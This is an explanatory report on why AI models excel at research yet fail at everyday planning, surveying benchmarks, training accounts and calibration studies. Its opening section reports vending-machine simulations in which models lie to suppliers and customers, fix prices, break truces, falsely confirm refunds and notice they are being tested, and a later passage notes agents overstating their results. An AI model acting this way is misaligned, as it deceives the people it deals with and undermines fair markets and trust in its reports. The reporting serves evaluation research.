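*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a game in July 2026 that began with a similar deal between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64, while Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the management and demanded a penalty.

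According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing might violate American competition law but later made similar proposals anyway. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Across six arena games, it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, as the Japanese site TechFeed points out. Both findings can be true, because a low rate in one set of tests doesn't guarantee good conduct in a year-long contest for money.

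The instructions encouraged ruthlessness by making profit the primary goal and telling each model that it would be "judged solely on your bank account balance". An earlier version reportedly told models to do whatever it took to maximise that balance. In the July arena game, management answered every complaint with the same message, saying it might or might not act, and never intervened. A person given these rules for a board game might bluff too, and people often make false claims about a rival's price when bargaining. But falsely telling a customer that a refund has gone through is harder to excuse.

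*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models also knew they were in a simulation. In the article, an Andon Labs founder doubts that models distinguish simulation from reality as reliably as a person playing a video game does. The models' apparent awareness of the test didn't affect them all the same way, and Fable 5.2 became timid. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real suppliers, but they show which tactics it will try when only the balance counts.

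| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and a customer, organised price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less than Opus 4.7 | No deception found, less price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined or proposed price-fixing in all six arena games |
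| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

Among the Claude models, better conduct went with lower profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called that model a step forward in alignment but a step back in performance. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deception returned in the next model the company tested, Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations. But GPT-6 Astra made more money than any of these Claude models without lying, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score.

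Getting better at the task doesn't prevent dishonesty either. The average balance rose by half from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Sol was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. The final balance alone doesn't show that the model's conduct got worse.

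## Why the gap exists

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap. One is that developers train models mostly on tasks that a program can grade. Another is that a conspicuous detail makes a model overlook something it knows. Small error rates may also add up over many steps, and everyday requests may depend on context that nobody wrote down. The comparison may also be unfair, because people judge research and everyday planning by different standards.

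### Training on what a program can check

In the best-known explanation, Andrej Karpathy argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to automate. "This is what's driving the 'jagged' frontier", he writes in a passage that appears in O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*.

His argument concerns a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, and a program such as a proof checker scores each attempt. Training then makes the kind of reasoning behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. Karpathy's review of 2025, excerpted by Willison (2025), describes this as a major new stage of training. Models that went through it learned to break problems into intermediate steps.

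Karpathy says in another passage on Willison's software blog that a model can practise a task this way only if the task can be restarted, attempted many times efficiently, and scored automatically. Proofs meet all three conditions. A real school pickup meets none, since each afternoon happens once and no program can check whether the arrangement suited the family. The simulated shop is in between. The year can be restarted and the bank balance is an automatic score, but one run takes thousands of messages, so practice is slow.

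Karpathy also blames chance differences in training data. According to notes on one of his talks, *Jagged Intelligence*, OpenAI's models improved sharply at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely because someone added a lot of chess data. The improvement had looked like a result of making the model bigger.

If Karpathy is right, rewarding a model for good travel plans should make it better at travel planning. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, tried this with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They tested it on 219 requests from real users of travel apps and supplied all the travel information in advance. Each plan received a score

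R = F + C + Q

F is +1 if the plan has the required format and uses only details from the supplied data, and −3 if not. C is +1 if the plan makes practical sense, for instance by visiting sights during opening hours, and −1 if not. Q measures qualities such as pacing, variety and fit with the user's wishes. A plan that fails F scores −3 in total, and one that passes F but fails C scores 0. Only a plan that passes both earns anything for Q.

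The researchers first trained the model to imitate example plans, then trained it further with rewards. The rewards covered only what fixed rules could score and left out anything that needed another language model's judgment, such as whether a plan met a user's specific request.

| Qwen3-14B on real requests | Passes on format | Makes practical sense, if format passes | Average score of valid plans | Average score of all plans |
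|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 67.3% | 3.49 | −0.24 |
| After imitation | 85.4% | 76.5% | 3.56 | 1.89 |
| After imitation and rewards | 90.3% | 78.5% | 3.52 | 2.20 |

Rewards did help, as Karpathy's account predicts, but imitation produced most of the gain. Nearly all of the gain also came from making more plans valid. The share of plans that passed both tests rose from 35% to 71%, while the valid plans themselves hardly changed. If their average score had stayed at exactly 3.49, the final figure for all plans would still have been 2.18. (The comparison may hide some improvement, because the model's few valid plans before training could have been for the easier trips.)

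A trip plan's quality is also harder to verify than a proof's correctness. Qu and colleagues asked 203 travel experts to compare pairs of plans. Two experts agreed about 72% of the time, and an automatic score matched the experts' majority view about 61% of the time. A developer who trained a model heavily on such a score would get plans that score well, but travellers may not prefer them.

Checks can help without training. Qu and colleagues also tried sending drafts back to the model with criticisms. This raised GPT-4o's share of valid plans from 62% to 82%, more than the trained Qwen model achieved, although each plan took about three times as long.

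### A puzzle that is too easy

A small experiment shows how training data can make a model good at hard problems and bad at easy ones. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a language model solely for the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random boards, solved each one with an algorithm, and trained the model to imitate the moves. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new boards.

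Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right answer was to do nothing. In both cases, it assigned its first mistake a probability above 97%.

The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably contain none. Every solution the model imitated passed through a board one move from the end, but only after a long series of other moves. The model learned to make the last move after those earlier moves and could not make it as a first move.

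The car-wash question may be a similar case. People write a lot about washing cars but rarely mention that the car has to be there, because it's obvious. The analogy is limited because frontier models are trained on far more varied data than Bhatia's model, which was trained only on the puzzle. Bhatia's result supports Karpathy's point about training data, but it doesn't test the one about verification because Bhatia used no rewards.

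### What the training account leaves out

Karpathy's account is hard to refute, because companies don't publish what they train on. Gemini 3 Pro did very well on formal puzzles and very badly on travel plans, even though a program can check an itinerary too. A defender of the account can reply that Google trained the model on puzzles and not on itineraries. That may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it.

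Freelance work is a more serious problem for the account, because scores on the *Remote Labor Index* rose steeply even though no program can grade the work and people have to judge it. The rise may have happened because skills learned on tasks that a program can check carry over to other work, or because developers have found ways to reward work without an exact check.

In one example, Karpathy contrasts ChatGPT's voice mode, which "will fumble the dumbest questions", with a paid coding model that can spend an hour restructuring a large program. But Willison points out that voice mode runs on a much older model, so the contrast partly reflects progress between model generations.

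### Knowing a fact and overlooking it

Models may know what an everyday plan requires and still fail to use that knowledge. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, traces this to habit. Models learn to recommend walking to nearby places because it is usually sensible, and they do so even when the person has to bring something that can't be carried. Average accuracy on questions with this kind of hidden physical condition was 40%. The paper attributes the errors to "a failure to activate that knowledge in context". Wu and colleagues call the effect salience bias, because the question states that the destination is 50 metres away but not that the car has to be brought there.

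The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who changed the question in several ways besides varying the distance. When they hid the distance, made it neutral or contradicted it, all seven models shifted towards driving. When they changed the goal, which makes the car necessary, the effects were smaller and went in both directions. The distance therefore influenced the answers more than the goal. One particular wording can't explain this, since six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings.

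Those models were small by the standards of late 2026 and answered without reasoning first. But Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, failed in a similar way in the engineering study. It accepted impossible designs that it rejected when asked only whether they were feasible.

Salience explains much less about travel plans. In *WorldTravel*, GPT-5.2 did no better when given a full list of opening hours and travel times, and nothing in such a list would draw it towards a particular wrong answer. Salience may have played a part in the office shop, where a customer's plea for a discount was right in front of Claudius and its policy was in older notes, but nobody has tested that.

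Salience alone also doesn't explain why research goes well, because mathematics is full of tempting wrong turns too, and the Fermat agents took some of them. Models may be misled just as easily in research, but with someone or something there to catch the mistake.

### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Small error rates can ruin a long task, as the travel plans showed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short, easy questions to measure their error rates. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

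Kelly and colleagues wrote new starting questions, each meant to test a single skill. They tried each question four times on each of five models from the first half of 2026, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a strong model's failure on it had to look absurd, which the researchers call "Shock Value". They kept 321 questions.

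The final exam has 136 families of four questions. Each family has a starting question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no web search and could not run code.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure, called family pass^4, covers four attempts at each of the four questions in a family, and a model passes only if all 16 answers are right. If p is the chance of a right answer and errors are independent, the chance of passing is

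p¹⁶

This gives 52% for a model with 96% accuracy and 72% for one with 98%. The five best models actually averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The models passed more families than they would have if their errors were independent, because the errors were concentrated in certain families. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right and passed 92.4% of families, compared with the 70% expected from independent errors. These rates imply that it missed between four and five of the 16 answers in a failed family, on average. Failures came more from question types that the model often got wrong than from isolated slips.

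The failures don't show that the models lacked the ability, because all five scored 100% on the lenient version of the measure, which requires only one success in four tries. But a user who asks a question only once can't tell whether the answer came from a successful try.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% to miscounting objects. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so a question with a picture was roughly twice as likely to be answered incorrectly as one without. Longer reasoning also helped far less with pictures than with text.

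The exam therefore measures seeing more than planning. Only four of its 136 families test common-sense and physical reasoning, the category closest to the car-wash question. Another 13 test constraints, but these are about an answer's format or what it must leave out, not budgets or opening hours.

Compounding errors also don't fully explain why models do better at research than at errands, because Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has far more steps than any school pickup. The proof checker Lean caught mistakes in the proof along the way, so compounding explains the gap only for tasks without such a check.

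### Different rules for research and errands

People hear about AI models' best results in research, such as the open problems OpenAI's model solved in October, and about their worst results in daily life.

The gap shrinks or reverses when researchers count only single attempts at both research and everyday tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did better on ShellBench errands than on harder freelance projects. GPT-6.2 Astra also did better on easier tasks, answering nearly 98% of First Exam questions on the first try but closing less than a third of the distance to a perfect score on the AI research tasks of *RSI Bench*.

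The comparison with people also needs care. The human raters for the First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, below the five best models. Even that figure overstates human accuracy, because the final exam includes only starting questions that at least three of four raters got right. If human errors were independent, people with 90.8% accuracy would pass only 21% of families. The true figure is probably much higher, because people's mistakes cluster too, but the published human result covers only single attempts.

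The way the First Exam selected its questions also contributes to the gap. A question qualified if models made at least one error in 20 answers, so one that they get wrong 1% of the time had an 18% chance of qualifying, while one that they get wrong 10% of the time had an 88% chance. The exam therefore has a larger share of questions that models tend to get wrong than ordinary use does, and its scores understate how well models handle easy questions in general.

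People who write expert tests select questions in the same way, often more strictly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, excluded any question that leading models answered correctly. A year later the best model on its leaderboard scored 38.3%, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). Models have improved a great deal since then. Because selection lowers scores on both expert and everyday tests, it can't by itself make models look better at expert work.

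Memorised answers can inflate models' exam scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and found signs that 13.8% of its questions had been in training data. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Memorisation probably isn't the only cause, since the science and technology subjects had the most leaked questions as a group but not the largest drops. Models could not have memorised the new proofs, so this objection applies only to their exam scores.

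Faulty tests can also cause attempts to be marked as failures. Koc and colleagues compared ShellBench with 26 other benchmarks and found that only seven reported that at least two people had checked every task. ShellBench used four reviewers, and its dinner task still failed hundreds of attempts that had chosen the right restaurant.

Some everyday failures remain under any fair scoring rule. In Opper's test of 53 models, 33 did not choose driving in any run, so keeping the best of ten attempts would not have helped them. On the *WorldTravel* tasks, people succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5.2.

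### Context that nobody wrote down

Many everyday planning failures could come from missing information. A parent planning Tuesday afternoon knows when school ends, which neighbour can help and what went wrong last time, but a model has only the request and any files it can open. A capable stranger given the same material would make the same mistakes or ask a lot of questions.

Models handle real requests less well than invented ones. Qu and colleagues gave six models, with no special training or prompting, 1,000 artificial travel requests as well as the 219 real ones. Among correctly formatted plans, the share that made practical sense was 13 to 39 percentage points lower on the real requests, depending on the model. GPT-4o's share fell from 94% on the artificial requests to 81% on the real ones.

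Missing context is only one possible reason for the drop. Real users also asked for trips that are harder to schedule even when the request is complete, such as a Harry Potter trail or a trip built around a meeting. Qu and colleagues excluded requests of fewer than ten words as too simple, but those requests leave out the most context, so the test may understate the problem.

Systems that translate a request into formal rules had even more difficulty. Two of them, using GPT-4o, produced plans that passed the format check for 37% and 58% of the artificial requests. In a preliminary trial on real requests, with little tuning, the figure was about 1%. Missing context and Karpathy's account are connected, because a program can check a plan only after someone has turned what the traveller wants into rules.

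Supplying the context fixed most wrong answers to questions like the car-wash one, but it made almost no difference in *WorldTravel*. In ShellBench's dinner task, the conditions were all in the user's files. Models can therefore fail to use information even when they have access to it.

### The explanations compared

| Case | Training on checkable tasks | Salient detail | Compounding errors | Unwritten context | Unfair comparison |
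|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Fits the proofs, but freelance scores rose without a checker | Untested | Doesn't fit unless a checker catches errors | Fits: the proofs had exact goals | Fits: the best proofs came from many attempts |
| Puzzles and itineraries | Unclear: programs can check both | Explains little | Fits, especially with many conditions | Explains little: full lists barely helped | Fits partly: the tests are strict, but people did better |
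| Car wash | Untested | Fits well | Ruled out: there is only one decision | Fits: stating the condition works | Explains little: many models failed every time |
| ShellBench errands | Untested | Untested | Fits partly: failures cluster in certain tasks | Fits partly: conditions lie scattered in files | Fits partly: grading is strict |
| Running a shop | Unclear: the score is automatic, but practice is slow | Possible, for discounts | Fits: early losses reduce later spending | Fits real shops better than the simulation | Unclear: the human figure is an estimate |

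No explanation fits every case. Stating the missing condition almost eliminates the car-wash failures but does little for the itinerary failures, so the two seem to have different causes. "Everyday planning" is therefore too broad a label for a single weakness.

The best explanation probably combines training with checking. Training affects which mistakes a model tends to make, such as recommending a walk for short distances, and checking determines whether those mistakes get caught. Mathematical research has an unusually good checker and most errands have none, which would produce a large gap even if models made mistakes equally often in both. GPT-4o's share of valid travel plans rose from 62% to 82% when only the feedback changed, which is some evidence for this.

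The evidence about causes is thinnest for errands. Koc and colleagues describe ShellBench as the only one of the 27 benchmarks to combine everyday tasks and safety requirements with a nearly complete comparison of models, harnesses and levels of reasoning effort. Those comparisons show which agents fail more often, but learning why so many failed to cover the school pickup would require changing the task itself, for instance by removing irrelevant files or adding a program that rejects any plan with an uncovered pickup.

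### Newer models

The best new models have largely closed the gap on short questions with a hidden condition, as the results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the engineering problems show. Scores on travel plans have also risen steeply.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A year earlier, visual puzzles had been a relative weakness of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

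Progress in consistency is less even. Claude Fable 5.2, which did very well on freelance projects, passed only 73.7% of families in the First Exam, far behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. There is no trend to report for errands yet, because ShellBench appeared only in November 2026.

Models are also improving at research, so the gap between their best and worst abilities may not shrink even as everyday failures become rarer. Tests could also make those failures look more persistent than they are. Google is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and it expects to use the winning entries in future versions of the First Exam. New models will then face questions chosen because recent models failed them, so their scores could stay below 100% for years even as ordinary users see fewer mistakes.

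## Whether people and models can foresee the failures

Knowing that a model gets 90% of errands right isn't enough to predict whether it will fail on today's errand. Calibrated trust means relying on a model only as far as it is likely to be right on the task at hand, so either the user or the model has to predict failures task by task. Experiments suggest that both are poor at this, although some recent models are much better at declining to answer factual questions they can't answer correctly.

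### Consultants with GPT-4

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the results no longer show what AI can do, but they are still useful evidence about how people rely on it.

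About half of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks about launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

The other half had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the right answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting, 60% did. On average, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points.

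The introduction seems to have made things worse, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Consultants who received it also spent 30% less time on the task than those without AI, while those who had GPT-4 alone spent 18% less. They may have become more fluent with the tool without learning when to doubt it.

GPT-4 also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who didn't know the right brand rated each recommendation for clarity and persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 10. Without AI, correct recommendations averaged about 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3. GPT-4 raised the scores of the wrong ones by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, which put them above correct recommendations written without AI.

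The 19-point fall on the brand task shows that experts can miss a failure in their own field, even when their bonuses are at stake and they are free to ignore the AI. It doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, because this was only one task, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without close human guidance.

Being good at the job doesn't reliably protect people either. Dell'Acqua and colleagues discuss a study of law exams in which AI helped weaker students a great deal, while stronger students did worse with it. In another study they discuss, of small businesses in Kenya, strong performers benefited from AI advice, while weak ones did worse when they followed it.

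### What one answer leads people to expect

People usually judge a model by the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step from one answer to the next the "human generalization function". They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

Here f is the model, x′ is a question the person has seen it answer, and x is a question it has not answered yet. The value b is the person's estimate of the chance that the model will get x right.

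The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from law to arithmetic. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no change in the estimate, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that were likely to cause one.

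A small language model could learn from the survey how people's expectations of an AI change after they see one of its answers. Its predictions suggest that a wrong answer changes expectations more often than a right one (46% of the time, compared with 32%). In one example, a mistake on a simple question about colours makes people doubt that the AI can handle complex chemistry, while a right answer makes little difference.

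These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they work badly for a model with uneven abilities. Llama-2 70B, for instance, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at simple arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic and a more capable one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose users know that the first model is limited to arithmetic but assume that the second can do all mathematics. They will ask the first model only arithmetic questions, and all its answers will be right. If they ask the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

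To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared people's estimated expectations with the actual answers of eight models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. Each prediction earned a score of

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much more the doubt matters. With α = 1, which suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 out of 1. With α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379. Alpaca, a far weaker model, came first with 0.392.

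That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap between first and last place is only 0.013 and the researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. With α = 99, the score also depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and GPT-4's score doesn't improve for having fewer wrong answers. A cautious user might still encounter fewer harmful mistakes with GPT-4 than with Alpaca.

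The eight models' similar scores imply that people would give any of them a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it was about to get wrong. GPT-4 gained no advantage because each right answer raises people's expectations, including for questions the model will fail.

People may have become better judges of models since 2024, and the models have changed, but better judgment can only help if a model's successes follow a pattern users can learn. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models estimate probabilities for individual cases in datasets. Performance varied widely between tasks that used the same dataset, and expertise in the subject didn't explain the differences. Even careful users may therefore learn little from testing a model on one question about how it will do on another question from the same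 dataset.

### Why questions tend to fall in large gaps

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* shows how an average score on published tests can mislead. Joshua Gans imagines all possible questions laid out along a line, with similar questions close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so it is least reliable in the middle of a wide gap.

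He compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose that the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres. But a question that is equally likely to fall anywhere on the bridge has an 80% chance of falling in a long gap, simply because long gaps take up 80% of the length. The average gap around a question is therefore

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

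The same reasoning applies to gaps of any length. If X is the length of a gap, the chance that a question falls in it is proportional to X, which makes the average gap around a question

E[X²] / E[X] = E[X] + Var(X) / E[X]

E[X] is the ordinary average of the gap lengths, and Var(X) is their variance, which measures how much they differ. The last term is zero only if all the gaps are equally long. If the known points lie completely at random, the variance equals the square of the average, and the typical question falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

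Gans also shows that the average squared error within a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. A tester who samples every gap equally would find an average squared error of 5/6 (about 0.83). A user would experience an average of 6.8/6 (about 1.13), 36% more.

This is a theory, and whether a test understates users' errors depends on how its questions were chosen. A test with the same mix of questions as everyday use has no such bias. *Humanity's First Exam* overstates users' errors, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had got wrong. Real questions also aren't spread evenly. Developers presumably gather the most training data on subjects that people often ask about, so many ordinary questions would be close to the training data.

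Gans's model may also explain why surprising failures continue as AI improves. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, making errors smaller everywhere but no more even. The average gap around a question would fall from 6.8 to 3.4 metres, but the average of all gaps would also halve, to 2.5 metres, so users' errors would still be 36% higher than the tester's.

The bridge example also shows the value of knowing where the gaps are. Suppose a user can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres. On Gans's scale, a perfect answer is worth 1, doing without the AI is worth 0, and an answer in a gap of X metres is worth 1 − X/6 on average. Someone who uses the AI for everything gets 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13, and would be better off without it. Someone who can tell the short gaps from the long ones uses the AI only in the short ones and gets 0.2 × (1 − 2/6), or about +0.13. With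 twice as many pylons, both kinds of gap are tolerable, so telling them apart no longer helps. Foresight therefore matters most for models that are useful but not yet good enough to trust with everything, which describes today's models on errands fairly well.

Users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but Gans proves that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Everyday planning has both problems. New models also appear every few months, and some of what users learned about the old ones no longer applies.

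### Whether models admit what they don't know

If a model's answers came with reliable warnings of uncertainty, users would have much less to learn about where it fails. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this for factual knowledge with a test of 6,000 specialist questions on 42 topics, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). One requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no web search and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

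The hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers don't count at all. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, which is different from how often its answers are wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with the results for two other models. Readers can also use the published figures to estimate how often each model is wrong when it answers, leaving aside partly correct answers.

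| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Estimated share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | at least 65% | 59% | at most 24% |

The 65% figure for Opus 5.5 follows from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra must have answered at least as many correctly, because only Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher percentage of correct answers. A hallucination rate of 59% therefore means that at least three quarters of the answers Astra gave were right, but a user can't tell which ones.

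Choosing a model requires considering both how many questions it gets right and how many it gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, Argon gets about 48 right and 2 wrong, and declines the rest. Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus gives 17 more right answers but also 15 more wrong ones, so Argon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does noticeably more harm than a right one does good. This is the case for questions about a guest's allergy or a school's closing time, though a model would normally look up such facts.

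OpenAI's models have improved a great deal, but not steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On a newer version of the test, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, even though the successor is the stronger model overall.

The rate also depends on the version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model, almost four times its rate on a new version a month later. The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed between versions, so the new questions evidently suited Argon better. Argon had the lowest rate among leading models on both versions, but the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

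A model that admits when it lacks a fact may still fail to recognise an impossible plan. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol guessed on about half of the facts they didn't know, yet both rejected every impossible design in Yang and Wang's engineering study. In the same study, Argon rejected few of the impossible beams. Argon mostly ran out of time, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect that models that hallucinate less will plan better.

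### Agents' predictions of their own success

A user delegating an errand needs to know how likely the whole task is to succeed. An agent's estimates are calibrated if it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. They discriminate if they are higher for tasks that succeed than for tasks that fail. An agent that succeeds at 22% of its tasks and predicts 22% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a user decide which tasks to give it.

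Models tend to be better at telling which tasks they are more likely to solve than at estimating how likely they are to solve them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones seemed less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. All the models answered without extended reasoning, which may have hurt their estimates.

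A user could correct for consistent overconfidence by trusting only the highest estimates, but the overconfidence can be very large. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish success from failure better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. This is surprising because an agent knows more after doing the work. Perhaps finished work looks convincing to the agent that produced it, much as GPT-4's wrong recommendations looked convincing to graders. The agents in Epoch AI's research test also made their results look better than they were. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated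 estimates by telling agents to look for bugs in the work, which suggests that asking "what is wrong with this plan?" is more useful than asking "is this plan good?"

The confidence a model states during a task can seem more informative than it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examined small Qwen2.5 models doing simulated household tasks. Over all the steps of 64 tasks, one model's stated confidence was higher in successful attempts than in failed ones 78% of the time. But successful and failed attempts differ in length, so a formula that only counts steps can do as well as a real signal. At the start of a task, when there are no steps to count, the model gave all 64 tasks a confidence of exactly 0.50. Larger models may well do better, but any test of their foresight has to use estimates made at the start, which are also the only ones available to a user deciding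 whether to delegate.

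## What to delegate and how to check it

How often a model succeeds is only part of what someone needs to know before handing it a task. The cost of a mistake matters too, and so does the chance of catching it in time. Delegating a task is worth

pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, V is the value of the completed task, L is the loss from an uncaught error, d is the chance that a check catches an error, and c is the cost of checking. The alternative, doing the task oneself, is worth V − t to someone who would get it right, where t is the cost of their time.

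The examples below use 62.5% for p, the share of single attempts that GPT-6 Astra passed in ShellBench. The other numbers are made up.

Suppose a dinner booking is worth £20 to a user and making it herself would take £15 worth of her time, leaving her £5 better off. A bad booking costs her £30, counting both the money and the spoiled evening. If she accepts whatever the agent books, delegating is worth only £1.25. If she spends £2 worth of time ringing the restaurant and comparing the booking with her friends' messages, and this catches 80% of errors, delegating is worth £8.25.

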